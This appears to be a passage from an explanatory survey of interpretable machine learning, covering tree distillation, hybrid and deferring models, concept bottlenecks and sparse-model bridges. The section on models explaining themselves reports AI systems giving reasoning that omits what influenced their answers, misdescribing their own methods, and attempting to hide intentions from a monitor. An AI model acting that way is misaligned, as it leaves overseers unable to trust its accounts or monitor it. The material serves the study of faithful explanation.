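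To find out whether it did, the lender would have to compare four models on the same test applicants. The accuracies here are invented:

| Teacher | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained on labels with a stronger search | Tree trained by the teacher | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 84% | 84% | 84% | The lender never needed the network. |
| 85% | 79% | 84% | 84% | The ordinary search was weak. The teacher is one way to make up for it. |
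| 85% | 79% | 79% | 84% | The teacher supplied something that the labels and the available searches did not. |
| 85% | 79% | 79% | 79% | Small trees may be unable to do the task, or nobody has found the right one. |

Researchers often report results only for the teacher, the tree trained on labels and the tree trained by the teacher. Readers can't distinguish the second row from the third using those three numbers, so a weak search can make a teacher look necessary.

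In an early and influential result from 2014, Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana found that shallow neural networks could be about as accurate as deep ones if they learned from a deep network's outputs. Similar shallow networks trained on the labels did worse. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, take this to mean that deep networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. Shallow networks aren't readable, so the result wasn't about interpretability, but it did show that a training method can fail to find a good model that exists.

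Ba and Caruana also used extra examples without labels, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose the lender has 5,000 old loans with known outcomes and 50,000 recent applications whose outcomes it won't know for years. A tree trained on labels can learn only from the 5,000, but a tree trained on the network's predictions can learn from all 55,000. If the second tree is better, that could be mostly because it had more examples, not because of soft targets or the network's complexity.

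The lender could separate these explanations by training both trees on the same 5,000 loans. It could also have a readable additive model label the recent applications. If a tree trained on those labels did just as well, the lender would not need a black box as the teacher. If outcomes for the 50,000 arrived, the lender might be able to train a tree on them without a teacher. Until then, using a teacher would have a real benefit, but that benefit would come from the shortage of labels.

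*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows theoretically that distilling a trained model can often take much less data and computation than learning from scratch. One of its algorithms efficiently extracts an explicit decision tree from a network that has implicitly learned one. Training the network also takes data and computation, so the saving is greatest when the network already exists.

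### Control policies, distilled and direct

The best evidence comparing distillation with direct training comes from control problems. A model repeatedly chooses an action, such as pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and receives a reward for doing well. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Training a decision tree directly is especially hard here because there are no labels for the correct action.

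Bastani and colleagues introduced a method called VIPER, which distils a neural network's policy into a tree:

1. Let the network control the system and record the situations that arise, along with its actions.
2. Fit a tree to these actions.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record what the network would have done in the situations that the tree gets into.
4. Add these to the data, fit a new tree and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

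When fitting each tree, VIPER gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose more future reward. The weight is the network's estimate of the future reward after the best action minus its estimate after the worst. The estimates might be 150 and 148 when the pole is upright, for a weight of 2, and 150 and 5 when it is about to fall, for a weight of 145. The tree can then differ from the network when either push would keep the pole up. On the video game Pong, the resulting tree played perfectly with 769 nodes (questions and endpoints), compared with 7,967 for a version without the weights.

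On one version of the cart task, a tree with a single question got the maximum reward of 200. A method that trained trees directly reached only 104 on the cart benchmark after 200,000 practice runs. At the time, this looked like strong evidence that the teacher was necessary.

Later work on direct training weakened that evidence. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises trees directly and reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a tree with the same kind of algorithm used for neural networks. The tree applies ordinary yes-or-no tests whenever it acts, but the algorithm treats each test's sharp cut-off as a gradual slope when calculating which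 way to move it.

The next table brings together the results for logic networks, the Dutch reoffending data and the control tasks. In the control rows, the stronger method is SYMPOL, higher scores are better, and the student is a distilled tree with up to eight questions per path:

| Task | Teacher | Trained directly | Trained directly by a stronger method | Trained or guided by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
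| Logic networks, average of 20 datasets | 85.5% | 76.9% | – | 77.1% |
| Logic network, income | 85.5% | 82.6% | – | 82.6% |
| Tree, Dutch reoffending | – | – | 66.6%, unfinished | 70.9% |
| Tree, cart and pole | 500 | 104 out of 200, older version | 500 | 476 |
| Tree, swinging a double pendulum up | −72 | – | −80 | −75 |
| Tree, driving a car up a hill | 95 | – | 94 | 96 |
| Tree, landing a spacecraft | 241 | – | −57 | −150 |
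| Tree, balancing a single pendulum | −191 | – | −323 | −854 |

Only the cart task has results in all four cells, and there a better direct method made a teacher unnecessary. The current version of the task is harder than the 2018 version, and Marton and colleagues found that VIPER scored 480 on it with trees of the same depth. Distillation did as well as direct training on the double pendulum and the hill, but much worse on the single pendulum. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for the distilled trees.

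Direct training has its own limits. On the spacecraft task, SYMPOL's tree did better than the distilled tree but much worse than the network. Perhaps no small tree can land the spacecraft reliably, or perhaps nobody has found one. SYMPOL also uses a black box during training, a neural network that estimates how well things are going and is discarded afterwards. The comparison therefore shows that a network doesn't have to supply the answers, though one may still help in training. SYMPOL's developers also made the comparison themselves, and they had a reason to tune their own method carefully.

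A student can perform well and still be unreadable. Bastani and colleagues distilled a policy for a simulated running robot into a tree that scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees fail Lipton's test of simulatability. But VIPER was designed mainly to produce policies that a computer could check, and large trees can still be good for that.

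### What a student inherits

A student that learns from its teacher's answers can also learn the teacher's biases. Suppose the lender's network refuses women more often than their repayment records justify. A tree trained on its decisions will tend to do the same, even if women and men actually repay at the same rate. Leaving gender out of the tree may not help if another feature, such as part-time work, predicts gender well. Mixing in some true labels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, in which students copied their teachers' mistakes more than their correct answers, suggest this is a practical risk.

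The tree can at least be inspected. A loan officer who sees a rule against part-time workers can ask why it is there and compare it with the repayment records. In the network, the same bias would be spread over many weights. But the officer has to recognise the rule as suspicious, and may not if it matches a common assumption about borrowers.

McTavish and colleagues' guided trees learn from the true labels, so they don't copy the ensemble directly, but they can still inherit its weaknesses. If the ensemble predicts badly for young applicants, the search may stop as soon as a subtree does equally badly for them, even though a better one exists. McTavish and colleagues prove a limit on this harm for a given set of candidate questions. The guided tree's score, which combines error and size, can be worse than the best tree's by at most the fraction of cases that the ensemble gets wrong and the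 best tree gets right. If the ensemble gets 150 of 1,000 loans wrong and the best tree would get 40 of those right, the guided tree's score can be at most 0.04 worse.

Some flaws come from the training data and would affect a model with or without a teacher. Marton and colleagues trained policies to cross a small grid, avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree from SYMPOL solved the task, but reading it showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. The neural networks did the same, so a student distilled from one would presumably have had the flaw too. After seeing the problem in the tree, the researchers retrained it with the goal and lava in random places, and the new tree handled the changes.

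Students can also have flaws that their teachers lack. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. Both played perfectly in 50 test games. An automatic check of every possible starting position then found one where the tree's paddle wavered near the edge of the screen and could miss the ball, a mistake the network did not make. Because the tree was small, the researchers could find the bad decision, add one question to correct it, and prove in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. They had no comparable proof for the network, which may have had other undetected faults.

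### Rudin's proposed mandates

Distillation would affect how organisations comply with the two rules that Rudin proposes for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule bans black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well, and selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. Companies could no longer make money by keeping their models secret, so Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. Rudin expects the rule to stop companies selling models that predict reoffending, and possibly credit-scoring models, but warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

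The rule depends on whether a readable model exists, and an accurate, readable student is proof that one does, regardless of how it was found. A regulator with query access to a company's black box could try to distil it, and a successful student would be evidence against the company. Companies might respond by limiting queries or banning distillation in their contracts, so the rule would probably need to exempt regulators from these restrictions.

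The rule also wouldn't stop anyone from training a black box. A lender could build a network, distil it into a tree and deploy only the tree. This fits Rudin's view that black boxes can be useful along the way, for instance to find out how well a model can perform, but generally shouldn't be the end product.

A failed attempt at distillation is much weaker evidence. A company could point to an inaccurate student and claim that no readable model can do the job. In 2018 the maker of a neural network for the cart task could have made the same claim based on the poor results of direct training, and later work would have proved it wrong. Before accepting such a claim, a regulator could reasonably ask for both a distilled model and a thorough direct search, and ask again when the methods improve.

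Equal performance is also hard to establish. Suppose the lender's network and tree disagree about 100 of 1,000 test applicants, and the network is right about 55 of them. The network is then one percentage point more accurate. But 100 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so the test can't show which model is better. A regulator would have to decide in advance how large a difference in accuracy matters, and how large a tree can be and still count as interpretable.

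The weaker rule only requires organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Rudin expects it to make them at least try such methods, and try carefully, since a poor attempt would invite criticism. But an organisation that wants to keep its black box has a reason not to try hard. It could run a greedy tree algorithm from 1984 and report an accuracy gap that a better search would have closed. Requiring a distilled student as well would make this harder. The organisation already has the teacher, so distilling a student would take little extra work, and outsiders could compare the student with the directly trained model. If the student were clearly better, they would know that the organisation's direct search had missed a usable, readable model.

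## Methods that mix training for interpretability with later explanation

The lender can use rules to decide the easy applications and its network to decide the rest. It can also rebuild the end of the network after training, or train the network so that later explanations are more likely to be true. These methods differ in what people can read, when it becomes readable, and whether the readable part produces the output.

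### Sending easy cases to rules

In *Hybrid Predictive Models*, Wang and Lin (2021) put a few rules in front of a trained black box. A case that meets one of the rules gets that rule's answer, and every other case goes to the black box. They define the system's transparency as the share of cases that the rules decide, which is a narrower meaning than Lipton's. It ranges from 0 for a black box alone to 1 for a rule list alone.

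Suppose the lender's rules decide 70% of applications and get 80% of them right, while the network decides the other 30% and gets 90% right. Overall accuracy is

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.83

so the lender is right about 83% of applicants and can tell 70% of them exactly which rule decided their case. What this costs depends on how the network would have done on the 70%. If it would also have been right about 90% of them, the rules cost 7 percentage points of accuracy. If it would have managed only 80%, they cost nothing.

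The program finds the rules by minimising the error plus a penalty for complexity, as CORELS does, plus a penalty for each case left to the black box. It requires only the black box's predictions, so a lender could apply the rules first and leave the remaining cases to a score whose formula the vendor keeps secret.

In one test, Wang and Lin predicted which people in a US census earned more than $50,000. The black box alone was 85.6% accurate. Putting two rules in front of it lowered accuracy to 85.0% and gave the system a transparency of 71.6%. But both rules predicted a low income, so every prediction of a high income still came from the black box. If the lender's rules similarly covered only approvals, only approved applicants would get readable reasons.

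A hybrid can also be worse than a plain readable model. On heart disease data, a linear model with 19 coefficients ranked patients by risk better than some of the hybrids did, and was readable for every patient. Wang and Lin reply that some users won't accept a weighted sum as readable, and those users would still have a reason to choose the hybrid.

### Which part to train first

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) compares two orders for training a black box and a set of rules. Training the black box first makes it possible to choose rules that correct some of its mistakes. If the rules are trained first, the black box can specialise in the cases the rules don't cover. It still trains on all the data, because the uncovered cases alone might be too few, but mistakes on those cases count for more, by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) in the main experiments.

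Ferry and colleagues adapted CORELS to both orders. The user sets a minimum transparency, and the program searches for the best rules that reach it on the training data. Earlier programs searched partly at random, so two runs with the same settings could send very different shares of cases to the rules.

On two census datasets, one about income and one about employment, the rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy. On the COMPAS records, some hybrids did better on new cases than the black box alone. In one of them, three rules about age and prior offences decided 42.7% of cases and a random forest decided the rest, with an overall accuracy of 68.1%.

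Ferry and colleagues attribute this gain to regularisation, limiting a model's freedom so that it fits less of the noise in its training data. A rule that predicts "no new charge" for everyone over 30 with no record can't fit accidental patterns within that group, as a forest can. Their mathematical analysis also suggests that some intermediate level of transparency is best, but it relies on a loose upper limit on the error, and they warn against taking its exact values seriously. In the experiments, the gain appeared mainly on COMPAS and mainly when the rules came first.

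### Trees that can defer

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, let each leaf of a tree either predict or defer to a black box. In the simplest version, a leaf defers if

black box's mistakes + λ × cases in the leaf < leaf's own mistakes

Suppose 100 past applicants reach a leaf. Predicting repayment for all of them would produce 20 errors, while the network makes 12. At λ = 0.05, deferring to the network adds a penalty of 5 to its 12 errors, for a total of 17, so the leaf defers. At λ = 0.10, the total is 22, so the leaf predicts repayment itself. The lender can tell a deferred applicant which answers sent her to the network, but not why the network refused her.

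The researchers expected this version, which grows an ordinary tree and only afterwards decides which leaves defer, to be a weak baseline. Two more elaborate methods took the black box into account while building the tree. Averaged over 15 datasets, all of them scored within 0.6 percentage points of one another. A theorem helps to explain why. If the black box is equally accurate everywhere and the ordinary tree is as good as a tree can be without deferring, the simple version's error exceeds the ideal by at most

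tree's error × (1 − 2 × tree's error)

For a tree with 10% error this is 8 points, and it cannot exceed 12.5. The elaborate methods did win on artificial data where the black box was much better in some regions than in others.

Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, a group that includes Rudin, pass deferred cases to a second small tree, then possibly to more, and only then to a black box. The table gives test accuracy when the black box could decide at most a quarter of cases:

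| Data | One tree, no deferral | Several trees, then XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike hire | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| FICO loans | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |

There was hardly any gap on the FICO loans, which fits Rudin's account of the FICO competition. Across all 25 datasets, the system needed to defer up to about 40% of cases to come within 2 points of XGBoost.

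Heile and colleagues also found a problem that overall accuracy can hide. Even with a single tree, the black box's error rate on deferred cases can be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the cases it decides. If the tree decides 75% of cases with a 2% error rate and the black box decides the other 25% with a 20% error rate, the overall error rate is only 6.5%, but a deferred applicant is ten times as likely to get a wrong decision and has no readable reason for it.

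Deferred cases are usually hard, which explains part of the difference. The rest may come from overfitting. A black box looks very accurate on training cases it has memorised, so the tree defers to it on cases like these, and the black box then does badly on new people. Heile and colleagues counter this by retraining the black box with the most weight on deferred cases and less on cases further from them.

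A tree can also use named concepts instead of raw features. To identify 200 species of bird, Schwartz and colleagues used a tree that either classifies a picture through at most eight questions about 112 concepts or passes it to an ordinary image network. Together, they matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck whose last stage was a neural network with about 60,000 weights, and the tree classified 57% of the pictures itself. For those pictures, the path through the tree fully explains how the concepts led to the species, but not how another network found the concepts in the picture.

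### Refitting a trained network

A concept bottleneck normally needs training data with concept labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add one to a finished image network instead:

1. Collect 50 pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and 50 that don't. Run the network on them and record its activations near the end.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights give a direction c for the concept.
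3. For each picture in the main task, measure how far the activations a extend in that direction: concept value = (a · c) / (c · c).
4. Train a sparse linear model to predict the answer from the concept values, and use it in place of the network's last layer.

The classifier in step 2 is an ordinary probe. Koh and colleagues pointed out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that finding a concept with a probe doesn't show how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. Step 4 avoids this problem because the new prediction depends on the concept values, and a person can edit those values or their weights directly.

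If the concepts miss something important, a second linear model can use the original activations to correct the prediction, which adds another unlabelled side channel.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 categories | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
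| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The figures for skin lesions measure how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, and the others are accuracies. On HAM10000, eight concepts were nearly enough to match the original model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also describe the ISIC result as a match, but that description is generous because the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736.

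The side channel recovers most of the losses, but *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that one version makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their side channel affected predictions mainly when the concepts gave a wrong answer. They acknowledge that it could dominate if the concepts were too poor for the task.

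Both "post hoc" and "intrinsic" correctly describe a network like this. The conversion is post hoc because it adds the concepts after ordinary training. The converted network's predictions have to pass through those concepts, so if there is no side channel, its last step is intrinsically interpretable. However, the concepts don't explain the original network. Accuracy on the 100 categories fell by 18 points after the conversion, so the two networks must disagree on at least 18% of pictures. If a lender converted its network but kept using the original to decide loans, the converted network would be a surrogate, although it would share most of its layers with the original.

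### Concepts that mean nothing

Good accuracy doesn't prove that the concepts in a converted network mean what their labels say. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that random directions can be competitive with real concepts. Suppose the lender's network ends in two activations, a₁ and a₂, and somebody makes up two "concepts":

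"has savings" = 2a₁ + a₂
"lost a job" = a₁ − a₂

The labels are meaningless, but the two values preserve all the information in the activations. Adding the two values and dividing by 3 gives a₁, and a₂ is just as easy to recover. A final layer can therefore make any prediction from these concepts that it could have made from the original activations. Real networks have many more activations, but if those vary in only a few independent ways, a modest number of random directions is enough to preserve the information.

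Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two ways a sincere attempt to teach a network a concept can go wrong. First, the pictures that teach the concept may look unlike the pictures in the task. To check for this, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeds easily, the concept may not carry over. Second, if another AI model labels the concepts, it may make mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but consistent ones, such as always labelling "sky" and "clouds" together, teach the network the wrong concept.

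### Changing the arithmetic

Other conversions change the network's calculations throughout. An ordinary neuron's total depends on the size of its inputs, the size of its weights, and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. A B-cos network fixes the size of the weights and raises the cosine to a power B. With B = 2, cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so a threefold difference becomes ninefold. Training therefore favours weights that line up with the evidence for an answer. For any given input, the whole calculation reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights in that sum serve as the explanation.

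In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) convert pretrained language models while fine-tuning them for a particular task, which takes much less computation than training new models from scratch. The lender could use such a model to see how much each word in a letter contributed to its score. However, the weights in the sum change from letter to letter, so the explanation for one letter can't be used to predict how the model will score the next.

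### Training a network so that explanations fit it

Madsen and colleagues' paper describes the intrinsic and post hoc paradigms and proposes three newer ones. The newer paradigms all leave the network's architecture unconstrained and use training to improve the explanations.

One approach trains the network to suit a particular explanation method. For example, an explainer might select a few words from each loan applicant's letter, and a predictor would then see only those words. This makes the predictions depend on the selected words, but the two models can develop a code. Suppose the explainer uses the whole letter to predict whether the applicant will default, then selects the word "the" if default is likely and "and" if it isn't. The predictor learns what each word stands for. Its predictions are accurate, but the explainer has already made the decision, and the selected words don't show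 how.

Neil Jethani and colleagues identified this problem in 2021. They addressed it by training the predictor separately, on inputs with random parts hidden, so that it never learns a special meaning for "the". Madsen and colleagues caution that the explainer may still give unfaithful explanations for unfamiliar inputs.

The explanation doesn't have to feed into the prediction. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d’Alché-Buc, in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, train an image network together with an interpreter that reads some of its hidden layers. The interpreter turns them into a small set of attributes and predicts the network's answer from a weighted sum. Training penalises

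- the network's errors,
- disagreement between the interpreter and the network,
- loss of information about the picture, measured by how badly another network rebuilds it from the attributes,
- using many attributes for one picture, or the same few for every picture.

The last penalty guards against another encoding, in which each attribute is just the network's score for one category under a new name. Parekh and colleagues treat disagreement between the network and the interpreter about a picture as a reason to doubt the prediction.

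They class the method as interpretable by design because the interpreter influences the network's training. But the network makes every prediction without the interpreter, and the same interpreter can be fitted to an already trained network. In a converted concept network, by contrast, the interpretable part is added after training but makes the predictions.

### Making faithfulness measurable

Another of the three paradigms trains the network so that people can test explanations of it. The obvious test is to hide the words that an explanation identifies as important and see whether the prediction changes. As with Guide Labs' validity condition, the test is fair only if the network was also trained on text with hidden words. Researchers have trained standard language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 this way without changing their architecture.

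Suppose the lender's network gives a letter a default probability of 0.81. Hiding "lost my job" lowers it to 0.45, while hiding three other words lowers it only to 0.79. "Lost my job" is clearly the better explanation, and a program can search for an even better one. The search takes a lot of computation because a 200-word letter has about 2.5 billion possible sets of five words, so the program has to take shortcuts and may miss the best set.

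The word scores are still a post hoc explanation, but the lender can measure and report how faithful they are. This is close to the graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for.

### Models that explain themselves in words

In the remaining paradigm, a model writes its own explanation, as chatbots do. The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on everything that led to the answer. But Madsen and colleagues consider this approach dangerous. People judge the explanations during training but can't see how the model reached its answer, so training rewards explanations that convince them. As of 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make such explanations faithful.

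Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

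Explanations given after an answer can also be wrong about the method used to reach it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in a 2025 study. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

An advantage of reasoning written before the answer is that the model uses the text as input when it generates the answer, so changing the reasoning can change the answer. On a hard problem, the model may need that reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor when a task was too difficult to do without written reasoning. Written reasoning is probably better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple preference,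 such as a bias against part-time workers, which needs no working out.

### Bridges between a dense and a sparse model

Weight-sparse transformers are easier to interpret than ordinary ones but require far too much compute to replace them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every neuron layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

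Training combines three kinds of error:

- The sparse model's ordinary error in predicting the next token.
- The translation error, which is the difference between the translated activations and the ones the other model really has at that point.
- The handover error. One model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes. The final probabilities should match those of the dense model.

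Ordinary distillation compares only the outputs, so a student can compute the teacher's answers in a different way. The handovers between the models make this harder. Suppose a dense model has encoded an applicant's debt by its sixth layer, while a sparse model has encoded only her late payments. Their outputs may match for most applicants, but if the dense model takes over from the sparse one at that layer, it will lack the information it needs about an applicant with heavy debts and no late payments.

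Each bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder whose directions are the sparse model's own activations. A separate autoencoder gives a list of directions at one layer, but the sparse model also has a small number of weights that show how one signal leads to the next. The sparse model also has its own attention layers, whereas Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders leave the original attention patterns unexplained.

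These tests may still miss differences between the two models. The models could take different steps between one bridge and the next, or agree on the training texts but differ on others. Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary. A stronger test is to change a readable signal in the sparse model, translate that change to the dense model, and check whether the dense model's behaviour changes as predicted.

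### Where each method falls

Whether a model is made interpretable during training or afterward is a poor guide to whether the interpretable part produces the output. The table also includes the two uses of a distilled student.

| Method | What people can read | When somebody arranges it | Does the readable part produce the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The rules, and why a case goes to the black box | Before or after training the black box | Yes for the cases the rules cover, no for the rest |
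| Converted network with concepts | Concept values and their weights | After the original training | Yes, but only partly if there is a side channel |
| B-cos language model | Each word's contribution to one answer | After general training, during fine-tuning | Yes, for that input |
| Explainer that selects the predictor's input | The selected words | During training | Yes, though the selection can hide a code |
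| Interpreter trained with the network | Attributes and their weights | During training | No |
| Network trained for fair hiding tests | Important words, with a measured faithfulness | Partly in training, partly afterwards | No |
| Explanation in the model's own words | The text | During training | Partly if it comes before the answer, no if it comes after |
| Bridges | The sparse model's circuits | After training the dense model | No |
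| Student that explains its teacher | The student | After training the teacher | No |
| Student that replaces its teacher | The student | After training the teacher | Yes |
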